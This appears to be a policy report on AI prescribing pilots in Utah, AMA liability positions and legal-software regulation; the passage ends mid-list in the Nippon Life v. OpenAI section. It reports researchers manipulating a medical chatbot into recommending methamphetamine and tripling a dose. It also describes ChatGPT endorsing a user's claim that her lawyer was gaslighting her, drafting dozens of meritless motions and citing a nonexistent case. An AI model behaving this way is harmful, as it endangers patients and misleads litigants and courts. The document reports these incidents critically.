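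### The medical board asks for a suspension

In March 2026 security researchers announced that they had manipulated the system behind Doctronic's public chatbot. They got it to spread vaccine conspiracy theories, triple a patient's dose of pain medication and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*. They said the flaws persisted after they alerted the company. They tested the public chatbot, and the renewal system has some safeguards of its own, including that it cannot raise a dose or prescribe a controlled substance. In its online status report on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged potential weaknesses under deliberate attack but judged harm to typical users unlikely. The test is better evidence of how the system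 responds to people trying to cheat it than of its mistakes with honest patients, which are the greater worry with a drug for high blood pressure.

On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members, eight physicians and three physician assistants, signed the letter. They wrote that each refill calls for a new assessment of the dose, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who don't get one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the board learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

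The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They described the board as advisory and invited it to review data and comment on future proposals. In a footnote, they added that the board should have written its letter in a public meeting.

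The reply addresses the board's request to suspend the pilot better than the reason for it. The pilot probably adds little risk while a doctor approves each renewal, but the board was objecting to the later stage, when the software decides first and a doctor may never review the decision.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions*, Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes bills to license AI medical services, blames such resistance on doctors' economic fears. That explanation fits anesthesiologists' resistance to Sedasys better than doctors' resistance to AI refills. Doctors usually earn little or nothing from renewing a prescription without a visit, and many resent the paperwork, though expired prescriptions do bring patients in for paid visits. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gave a medical reason in the same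 article, saying that patients on blood thinners can develop bleeding ulcers and that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months.

### Five months of results

In May the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. The software referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor. Doctors considered about three in ten of these referrals overly cautious.

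A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals and usually sided with the software. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97 percent of recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the decision appropriate. That figure is a little high because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had accepted. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the office has begun an independent review. After about three months, the office reported that it knew of no serious safety incident and that Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst.

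Before the pilot, Doctronic had reported a much higher figure. In a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, Doctronic's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2 percent of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81 percent. The study did not test renewals, and Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have asked for data on refills before the launch.

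The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, wrote to the board on June 25, urging it to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe. It did not ask for a suspension. The college argued that the software's agreement with reviewers cannot establish safety by itself, and that a proper evaluation would also look for significant problems the software misses. It also warned of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

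The published agreement numbers have a serious weakness, because they don't catch questions the chatbot fails to ask. If it never asks about black stools, a sign of bleeding, both the software and a doctor reading its summary will miss the warning sign, and the case will count as agreement. Comparing the software's patient history with one a clinician takes separately would catch this, as would following patients for several months.

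### Legion's renewals and Nolla's first prescriptions

Utah signed an agreement with Legion Health in March 2026, while the argument over Doctronic was still growing. Legion's software renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, but it is not allowed to handle benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce says the software must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent reviews should reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. Read literally, that could leave a suicidal patient waiting three working days.

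Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's sets pass marks. Doctors must agree with more than 98 percent of the first 250 decisions, which allows up to four disagreements, and with more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which allows up to nine. Doctronic's rates of 91 and 97 percent would both have failed if the state had counted agreement in the same way.

Nolla's pilot goes further because its software diagnoses the patient and writes the first prescription. Adults in Utah submit photographs of their face and answer questions in an app, and the software picks from a fixed set of creams and gels such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It cannot prescribe pills, and it turns away or refers anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The company says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the software's recommendations in earlier cases.

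ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which physician review decreases in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample once a week until the pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

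The state's account of such pilots describes stricter review at the start. Two Utah doctors must independently approve each prescription. To advance, the software needs at least 95 percent agreement and no missed "hard stop", meaning a patient it should have refused. Doctors then review weekly, and later check at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month. The accounts differ on the number of doctors and the timing, but in both, doctors eventually review a sample of cases instead of every one.

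| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose milder acne and prescribe creams |
| Doctor approves each case first | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each case afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next stage, 500 patients |
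| Later checks | 5–10 percent a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement needed to advance | No number in the original contract | Over 98 percent, then over 99 | At least 95 percent, by the state's account |

Nolla's shorter first stage makes sense because its mistakes would do less harm. The wrong acne cream usually means sore skin and a wasted month, while the wrong decision on a blood thinner can kill. But a first prescription carries a risk that a renewal does not, because no doctor has made the diagnosis. An error that affects one patient in 100 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing among the 100 patients in the first stage, after which the software prescribes by itself.

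### The FDA or the state

Software that decides whether a patient should stay on a drug resembles both a practitioner, whom a state would license, and a device, which the FDA would regulate. Doctronic's executives consider their software part of the practice of medicine and therefore a state matter. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, likewise cited the state's scope-of-practice laws when explaining the pilot to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But the FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and some experts believe that this includes Doctronic's software.

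Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that sandboxes can waive state requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before launch, and whether an AI may prescribe at all. Doctronic's agreement with Utah leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. Its executives would not say whether they had sought any. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had authorized no AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation. The agency has signaled a hands-off approach.

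Federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, which may be one reason every order in these pilots carries a doctor's name. In the later stages, that doctor may never have seen the order. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a licensed practitioner still issues it, through the protocol physicians set for the software. If a court or the FDA disagreed, the state's promise not to enforce its own laws would not protect Doctronic.

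The choice of regulator also affects when evidence becomes available. IDx had to test its product in a trial before selling it, whereas Doctronic is producing its first evidence on renewals while patients use the product. Utah can argue that a doctor's approval makes the early stage safe and that real patients teach more than a trial would, but this argument weakens as doctors stop checking. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the office's slides for the medical board, lists several ways to regulate such software permanently. Under one of them, the FDA would evaluate the software's training and the state would supervise a "digital residency" before it practices.

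### Who can stop a pilot

Either the AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and the ordinary licensing laws then apply again. Neither the medical board nor the American College of Physicians can end it, though a pharmacist can hold up a single prescription. In the pilots that start new treatments, including Nolla's, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and automatically returns the system to full physician review. Doctronic's original agreement does not provide for this automatic return.

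Unlike North Carolina's dental board, Utah's medical board could not drive out a competitor. The power to stop a pilot belongs to the office that negotiates the agreements and has a duty to foster innovation. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the group overseeing the refill program as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The state says it has no financial interest in any company's success, but officials would naturally hope that a program they built turns out well. Doctronic already wants to add more drugs, perhaps including the injectable ones it first left out.

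Doctors helped design the first pilot, as outside reviewers for the state and as advisers to Doctronic. Under Doctronic's proposal, the board's role was to receive the results. After the April letter, the office set up a joint working group with the board and now brings new proposals to that group before approving them. It also recruited an advisory group that includes Mello, and asked the board to help evaluate about 40 proposals. This looks like a trade in which the pilot continued and the board got to comment on later ones, without a veto. It is unclear how many of the changes to Doctronic's pilot came from the board, since other critics were asking for similar ones.

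Other doctors work for the vendors. Zaid Fadul, a physician and Nolla's chief medical advisor, is also on the team of doctors overseeing its pilot. The office says independent auditors will also check the companies' figures. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and any extension was up to the office.

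## The American Medical Association's terms on licenses and liability

Utah's pilots suspend licensing rules for one company at a time, for a limited period. Three bills elsewhere would change the rules by letting AI prescribe under federal law or hold a state license. The American Medical Association (AMA) responded during 2026 with policies and frameworks that amount to its opening terms in a negotiation. Physicians would keep the license and the final decision, and the companies that make AI software or require its use would pay when the software harms someone.

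### Three bills to let AI practice

Under federal law, a pharmacist needs an order from a licensed practitioner to dispense a prescription drug. H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI count as such a practitioner if the FDA has authorized the technology and the state allows it to prescribe. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution for the AMA's private practice section, still described the bill only as introduced. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

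Because of the second condition, H.R. 238 would change little until a state acted, as Idaho would with House Bill 945 and Iowa with House Study Bill 766. Both bills would require audits and create licenses for autonomous AI providers, meaning systems that diagnose or prescribe without human supervision. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that lawmakers had advanced both bills by mid-2026, but not that they had enacted them. If neither became law in the 2026 session, the sponsors have to start again in 2027. The Cicero Institute, the think tank that blames doctors' resistance to AI on economic fears, has written a model bill for other states.

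A license would let software practice medicine and give the state some power over it. The state could demand audits, and it could withdraw permission, which would stop the system for every patient in the state at once. Utah's AI office already has that power over Doctronic, but only through a contract it negotiated. A statute would apply the same terms to any company that met them. A license assumes fairly stable competence, which is reasonable for a doctor from one month to the next, but a vendor can replace the model behind its product overnight.

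Tyroch's resolution cited H.R. 238, the Utah pilot and the Cicero bill as reasons for the AMA to act. It called for the association to draft model legislation barring AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also called for a law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI. Such a resolution is only a request to the House of Delegates, the physicians and medical students who set AMA policy, but by November the AMA had taken a similar position on licenses.

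### June to October: who directs the software

The AMA announced that its House of Delegates had adopted policies at its annual meeting in June under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions by itself. One resolution commits the association to seeking laws requiring that AI tools "be used at the direction of the treating physician", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a blog's repost of a news story. The later stages of Utah's pilots would probably break such a law, because the software issues the prescription before any doctor has seen the case. IDx-DR might comply, since a physician can order the eye test even if nobody in the clinic can check the result.

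Standing AMA policy, which Tyroch reprints, is stricter about who may check. It calls for a "qualified human" in most medical decisions that involve AI, defined as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. A primary care doctor using IDx-DR would not qualify. Neither would a nurse practitioner, although many states let nurse practitioners prescribe independently. Excluding the primary care doctor has a safety reason, because someone who cannot do a task is less able to catch mistakes in it. Excluding the nurse practitioner looks more like the AMA's old dispute with nurses over scope of practice.

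The June policies also cover insurers that use AI to decide whether to pay for treatment. The AMA opposes replacing physician review of these decisions with software, and wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind a refusal. It also wants regular audits, including one whenever the model, its training data or the guidelines change significantly, and a full review every year. Physicians have a financial interest here, since a refused claim often means a lost fee, but a license for AI would also need audits triggered by changes to the model. The AMA asks for this oversight of the whole system when insurers run the software, and relies more heavily on review of individual cases when physicians run it.

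In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit for people who work in digital health, published a framework on the physician's role. It lists "five enduring responsibilities", including human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology, according to Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026). The society is not an automation vendor, so this was not a coalition between a profession and AI developers.

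The same week, an opinion piece in JAMA by the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and others took the opposite view, arguing that AI already rivals or beats doctors at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatment, and that keeping a human in the loop may make care worse. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that running a diagnostic test does not in itself count as practicing medicine. This answer is risky for the AMA because state laws generally reserve the practice of medicine to license holders, so a vendor whose product only performs a test could quote Whyte to argue that it needs no license and no physician.

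On October 13 the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. Bruce's *Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (2026) reports that the framework sets out four questions to guide liability and licensure. The word "earn" in the title is a partial concession that software could gain clinical authority. If it can, the AMA's objection is partly to the present evidence, and a vendor could answer it with a good trial. The June policies, however, rule out autonomous decisions on principle, whatever a trial shows.

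### October: dividing the bill

The AMA released its liability framework on October 29 as a follow-up to guidance on how organizations should govern clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy the tools. In the association's view, doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they have little control over how companies build the tools and how organizations deploy them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

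The principle behind the division is older. Since 2019 AMA policy has placed liability on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. The association's standing policies, together with one that Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes from November, turn that principle into fairly specific duties:

- **Physicians** would answer for their own care, and for using a product they knew, or had reason to know, was unsafe. They would not be liable for harm from a product they had used as intended.
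- **Developers** would answer for their products' failures. Those selling autonomous systems would have to accept liability for misdiagnoses, in their contracts as well as in principle. The AMA wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- **Hospitals, insurers and others** that require the use of a particular product would answer for the harmful errors that result.

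The American Medical Association (AMA) wants anyone who imposes a gag clause, which forbids users to discuss a product's flaws or the harm it has done, to be liable for any harm. It also wants insurers to refuse to pay for systems sold with such clauses.

Private contracts can undo much of this through indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. If a patient wins $1 million from a vendor whose contract obliges the hospital to indemnify it, the hospital bears the loss and the vendor has less reason to fix its product. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets these clauses. Doctronic's agreement with Utah also contains an indemnity, but there the vendor protects the state.

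Vendors also shift losses less visibly, through their contracts. KevinMD (2026), in an opinion piece on AI-written medical notes, describes how vendors usually disclaim responsibility while the clinician reviews and signs the notes. A hospital's lawyers can negotiate these terms, but a two-doctor practice probably has to accept them.

### November: no license for AI

At its November meeting, the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's license, which it explained in the article *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. The policy is a direct response to the Idaho and Iowa bills. Both bills concern "AI providers" rather than physicians, so a legislature could try to get around the policy by calling the license something else, but this would still conflict with the June demand for a treating physician's direction.

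In the same week, the AMA called for state and federal laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. Its 2019 policy covered autonomous systems such as IDx-DR, and the newer request also covers tools whose output a physician reviews and can reject.

### A missed tumor

In a hypothetical case, a woman goes to an emergency room with a bad cough. The hospital's software labels her chest X-ray as normal, the doctor glances at the image and agrees, and she goes home. Eleven months later, another doctor finds lung cancer and sees that it was faintly visible on the first X-ray. Surgeons could have removed the tumor at the time of the first visit, but it has since spread.

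Under ordinary malpractice law, she has to prove that the first doctor's care fell below the professional standard and that earlier treatment would have helped. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* describes the main test as whether a similarly trained physician would have made the same decision. The software's "normal" reading is evidence that the mistake was reasonable, but it does not excuse the doctor. If she wins, the doctor's insurer pays, often along with the hospital that employs the doctor. If the software had flagged the tumor and the doctor had dismissed the warning, she could use that against the doctor too. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard may also shift as more doctors use AI, until failing to consult the software counts as careless.

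If most emergency doctors would have missed the tumor, the patient's claim against the doctor fails and she has to turn to the vendor. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, says in Medical Brief that she may be unable to learn how the system works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or show that the AI caused her injury, and that the defendants may blame one another. Bettelheim reports that the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case over the tool because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

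| What the evidence shows | Ordinary malpractice law | The AMA's terms |
|---|---|---|
| A competent doctor would have seen the tumor | The doctor is liable, and often the hospital | The vendor is liable if the doctor used the software as intended |
| A competent doctor would have missed it | The doctor is not liable, and the patient must prove a case against the vendor | The vendor is liable, but the patient may still have to prove a defect |
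| The hospital required doctors to use the software | The same tests apply, and the hospital may also answer for choosing it carelessly | The hospital is liable for the harmful error |
| The doctor knew the software missed tumors of this kind | The doctor's defense is weaker | The doctor probably loses the shield |

Much depends on the words "as intended", because the vendor writes the instructions. If the instructions tell the doctor to read every X-ray independently before looking at the software's answer, a doctor who only glanced at the image did not use the product as intended, and loses the liability shield when it is most needed. Vendors could easily put that instruction in every manual, and the AMA's terms would then leave physicians roughly where the Alabama agreement left them.

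### Control without liability

Critics can fairly say that the AMA wants physicians to keep control without the liability that normally comes with it. The association insists that physicians direct the use of AI because they can catch its mistakes, but it also asks for protection from lawsuits because they often cannot, for example when the software relied on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete lab results. If doctors can catch an error, it is hard to see why they should not be liable for missing it, and if they can't, patients are paying for a check that does nothing.

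The AMA's best reply is that doctors can catch only some errors. A doctor can notice that a recommendation does not fit the patient in the room, but not that a model does badly on images from a certain brand of scanner. Suppose the software makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 cases. A doctor who uses it on 2,000 patients a year will meet the mistake about twice, and may not recognize it either time. A vendor with five million cases a year has 5,000 examples, and can correct the mistake everywhere with one update. Holding the vendor liable for hidden defects is therefore more likely to prevent the next injury than holding the doctor liable. The law treats other products the same way, and few people would blame a surgeon for a pacemaker that failed because of a manufacturing fault.

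This reply justifies a narrower shield than the AMA has requested, one that covers only defects a careful physician could not have found. Malpractice law already usually excuses a physician for missing those, though only after a lawsuit. The narrower shield would not cover an emergency doctor who glanced at an X-ray that a competent colleague would have read correctly. Protecting that doctor would weaken the incentive to look carefully, and careful review is the reason for requiring a physician. The AMA's terms would shield the doctor from lawsuits but not from discipline by a licensing board, the reverse of Utah's terms for Doctronic's doctors.

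If a state passes the shield first, without the insurance requirement, the woman with the missed tumor can no longer sue her insured doctor, only a startup that may have no money. If it passes both but does nothing about proof, she still has to show what went wrong inside a system she cannot inspect. The AMA's package protects patients reasonably well if states adopt all of it, but physicians would benefit even if states passed only the shield.

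In return, the AMA can offer its support for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors, and it told the White House that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI (AMA comments on the federal AI action plan). Vendors want doctors as customers, so these limits could also increase their sales. The argument about hesitation is weaker than it was, though. In a 2026 AMA survey that JUCM cites, 81 percent of physicians reported using AI at work, about twice the share in 2023. But much of that use may be low-risk, such as drafting notes, and doctors may still hesitate to use AI for diagnosis.

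### Hospitals and vendors respond

Hospitals side with the AMA on vendors. They generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, Bettelheim reports, because users can't easily find flaws in a "black box". A 2026 AMA resolution quotes the American Hospital Association asking for standards that would bind developers after a product is finished. But the two groups' interests diverge when hospitals require doctors to use particular tools, because the AMA wants hospitals to pay in those cases.

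Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, which includes hospitals and technology companies, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. He says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that care providers remain liable in most states when an AI tool goes wrong. Hospitals particularly fear agents that act outside their protected systems and expose patient records. Anderson sees Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a possible sign that vendors will accept a share of liability, at least for semi-autonomous products. IDx's earlier promise to pay for its software's errors is a similar sign, but both companies sell a product that does one defined job. A developer of a general-purpose model, which a hospital might use for thousands of different tasks, would find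 that risk much harder to price.

AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has concentrated on the FDA. It wants the agency to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI, and to avoid post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This position affects liability, though it doesn't directly answer the AMA on the issue, because post-sale monitoring produces the records an injured patient would need to prove a defect. Courts may settle part of the dispute before any legislature does. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. If Hilbert is right, the AMA may get much of what it wants from developers without giving up anything in return.

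## Legal software and the unauthorized practice of law

Companies can sell legal software without federal permission, unlike much medical software, so they have tended to launch first and argue about licensing afterward. Lawyers have more control over that argument than doctors do, because in most states the supreme court decides who may practice law, and the judges, bar officials and attorneys on both sides all belong to the profession. Even so, lawyers have rarely kept a popular product off the market for long.

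### Information and advice

In most states anyone may give out legal information, but only a lawyer may give legal advice. Telling a tenant that landlords in the state have 30 days to return a deposit is information, but telling her to sue because her landlord missed the deadline is advice, since it applies the law to her facts and recommends an action. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, go on selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because he had written for the public at large and had no relationship of trust with any particular reader.

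A legal book is the same for everyone, and readers work out which parts apply to them. A will-writing program asks whether the customer has children under 18 and, if so, adds a clause naming a guardian. Someone chose that rule in advance for all parents of young children, and nobody looks at the individual customer's family. The program resembles a book because its text is written in advance, but it also resembles a lawyer because it asks questions and then drafts a document. A test based on whether a person applied the law to the customer's facts gives no clear answer, because software applied it.

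Courts have looked at how much the program decides. The federal appeals court for the western states found the vendor of one bankruptcy program liable for the unauthorized practice of law, according to FindLaw's *Software Provider Liable for Unauthorized Practice of Law in Ninth Circuit*. The program chose which exemptions (the property a bankrupt person may keep) to claim and supplied the legal citations, and the vendor had compared the service to a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer". The court limited its ruling to those facts.

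A single chatbot conversation can cross the line into unauthorized practice without anyone noticing. In *Containment and Counsel*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, Forrest and Caravello describe a tenant who asks a chatbot about a security deposit. The chatbot may begin with the general rule in the tenant's state, then say that the tenant has a good chance of recovering the money on these facts, and finally offer to write the claim.

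The distinction depends on how personal a statement is, not on whether it is accurate. A website can lawfully publish a wrong deadline, while an unlicensed person who gives a neighbor correct legal advice may be committing a crime. There is little evidence that enforcement prevents much harm. When the Stanford legal scholars Deborah Rhode and Lucy Ricca surveyed enforcement officials for a 2014 article, roughly two-thirds could not recall a case from the past year that had seriously injured the public. That doesn't prove such cases are rare, because some victims never learn of the harm, such as a person who dies with a badly drafted will.

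### Texas bans a program, then changes the law

Quicken Family Lawyer, a program from the Iowa company Parsons Technology, provided wills, contracts and other forms with instructions for completing them. Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor, appeared on screen to guide the user. The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee, which the Texas Supreme Court appoints to enforce the state's licensing law, sued Parsons. Six of the committee's nine members were attorneys, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc.*

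Texas defined the practice of law to include any service requiring "legal skill or knowledge", such as preparing a will whose legal effect depends on the facts. In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas held that selling the program met this definition and banned it from the state. According to the Casebriefs summary, even advising someone whether to file a form takes legal skill. By that reasoning, much ordinary self-help legal publishing would also have been illegal.

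The ban lasted about five months. The legislature amended the definition of the practice of law, with immediate effect, to exclude software that "clearly and conspicuously" tells users it is no substitute for an attorney. The Fifth Circuit then threw out the judgment in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999). The committee that had won in court was made up mostly of lawyers, and elected legislators had more reason than it did to listen to people buying cheap wills.

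The outcome did nothing to improve quality. Vendors must print a warning, but no one has to check that the forms are correct, so a program full of mistakes is lawful if it is clearly labeled. The outcome also did not really divide the market, because vendors got all of the self-help trade and lawyers got nothing in exchange. Customers got lower prices and the right to take their own risks, which may well have been worth more to them than a check they would have had to pay for.

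### LegalZoom and the North Carolina State Bar

LegalZoom sells documents online, using customers' answers to a set of questions to fill in a template for a will, a lease or a new company. Several states challenged this. LegalZoom paid $20,000 in costs in Washington State and attorneys' fees in Missouri, according to Bloomberg BNA's *LegalZoom fought the North Carolina bar and LegalZoom won*. The Missouri case was a private lawsuit. When Fortune's *Can software practice law* (2011) covered it, the overturned Texas judgment appeared to be the only earlier court ruling on whether such self-help software was legal.

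The longest fight was in North Carolina. In 2011, LegalZoom sued the State Bar, the agency that regulates the state's lawyers, for the right to sell there, and the Bar replied that the company was practicing law. The Bar had also refused to register LegalZoom's prepaid plans, which let subscribers consult independent lawyers. LegalZoom added a federal antitrust suit in 2015. Today's General Counsel's *Antitrust Settlement Lets LegalZoom Operate in N. Carolina* (2015) notes that this suit followed the Supreme Court's ruling against the state's dental board, a decision that made boards of practitioners much easier to sue.

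The two sides settled that October. The terms appear in the North Carolina Superior Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. North Carolina State Bar* (2015). The Bar agreed that LegalZoom's software was not practicing law, provided that for up to two years the company met six conditions:

- It had to let customers see the blank template or the finished document before paying.
- A lawyer licensed in North Carolina had to review every template, including every part that might appear in a finished document, and customers could ask for that lawyer's name.
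- It had to tell customers that the forms do not replace an attorney.
- It had to disclose its legal name and address.
- It could not disclaim warranties or liability, or limit what a customer could recover.
- It could not force customers to bring disputes in another state.

LegalZoom could also register its prepaid plans, and both sides promised their "best efforts" to get a bill, HB 436, through the legislature. Their joint support for the bill looks more like a way to end four years of litigation than a sign of friendship.

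Both sides claimed victory. Rawlings (2016), in *NC State Bar-LegalZoom Settlement Sets Stage For Legislative Action*, told the state's lawyers that the State Bar got the consumer protections it wanted. LegalZoom (2015) said in its press release that the agreement required no material change to its business. Bloomberg BNA reports that the company also maintained that lawyers had been reviewing its forms all along. If so, the settlement made an existing check compulsory and did little to improve LegalZoom's own documents.

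The review requirement still has some value because it binds competitors who might otherwise skip the review. It is a form of system oversight, in which a lawyer approves the template once instead of approving each customer's document. This saves work. A questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no questions can produce more than a million different documents, too many for any lawyer to read, from a set of clauses that one lawyer can read in full. However, the review doesn't catch sound clauses that are wrong for a particular customer. If the program gives a guardian clause to a customer whose children are grown, or leaves a stepchild out of a will because no question mentioned stepchildren, the document can fail even though every part of the template is correct.

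The ban on disclaimers probably helps customers more than the review does, because it also covers mistakes that a reviewing lawyer would not see. The American Medical Association is now asking AI developers for much the same thing, and North Carolina's lawyers got LegalZoom to accept the ban a decade earlier.

The legislature passed the bill in 2016. Rogers (2016), in *N.C. Law Regulates LegalZoom, Other Legal Doc Providers*, reports that the law kept the six conditions and added a customer complaint process and yearly registration with the State Bar, which costs $100 the first year and $50 a year after that. The Bar cannot refuse a registration. Ken Friedman, LegalZoom's head of legal affairs, had worried that smaller firms might meet the same obstruction and lack the money to fight it. But a small firm still has to pay lawyers to review its templates, and it spreads that cost over fewer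 customers than LegalZoom does.

The settlement left legal forms to software and legal advice to lawyers, some of whom now get clients through LegalZoom's plans. It also made the software subject to a modest quality check and a strong liability rule. None of the conditions requires a new review when the law changes or a report to the Bar when documents turn out to be defective. They also depend on a lawyer approving a blank template, which doesn't exist when a chatbot writes a new lease for each user.

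### DoNotPay and the FTC

DoNotPay began as a tool for contesting parking tickets and later advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have its AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. He called it off, saying state bar officials had warned of possible jail time.

MillerKing, a small Chicago law firm, sued DoNotPay for unlicensed practice and false advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm could not show that it had lost a client or suffered any other concrete harm. That is some evidence against the idea that robot lawyers were taking lawyers' business.

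In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead accused DoNotPay of deceiving customers, without addressing whether the company had practiced law. According to its complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed attorneys to judge the quality of its legal output. The company had also promised to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. DoNotPay settled without admitting liability. It agreed to pay $193,000, to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence. The FTC finalized the order in February 2025.

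The FTC's case has an advantage over a licensing case because it depends on whether the product does what the vendor says. A company may advertise a robot lawyer if it tests the product and the product passes. The order did not divide the market, since it gave lawyers no fees or reserved tasks. Its effect on quality is indirect, though, because a vendor can comply by dropping the claim and selling the same untested product. The FTC also did not count how many users had lost a case or missed a deadline, so the $193,000 the company paid is a poor measure of the harm.

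### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The first large test for general-purpose chatbots came from an insurance company. Graciela Dela Torre had sued Nippon Life Insurance Company of America after it stopped paying her disability benefits. They settled in January 2024, with Dela Torre giving up all further claims, and the court dismissed the case permanently. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and the lawyer explained that this was impossible.

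What happened next comes from the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed in federal court in Chicago on March 4. Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her. The chatbot's answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied three weeks later, writing that "second thoughts are not a valid reason". By Nippon's count she followed that motion with 21 others, a subpoena and eight notices, then added Nippon to a second lawsuit and filed 44 more motions and similar papers there. One filing cited a federal decision called *Carr v. Gateway* that does not exist. (The Illinois Supreme Court did decide a case of that name, on arbitration, in 2011, so the chatbot may have garbled a real one.)

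Nippon attributes the papers to ChatGPT partly because of their phrasing and their scales-of-justice icons. Dela Torre had told the court that she regarded ChatGPT as a tool for people without lawyers, so there is little doubt that she used it. Forrest and Caravello point out that it is less clear how much the chatbot recommended and how much she decided herself.

Nippon sued OpenAI and not Dela Torre, on three theories:

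1. **Interference with a contract.** Nippon must show a valid contract that OpenAI knew about, that OpenAI intentionally and unjustifiably induced a breach, and that the breach caused a loss. It argues that OpenAI knew of the settlement because Dela Torre had described it to ChatGPT.
2. **Abuse of process.** Someone abuses process by using a court procedure improperly for an ulterior purpose, which Nippon says was revenge. OpenAI allegedly aided this by supplying the papers.
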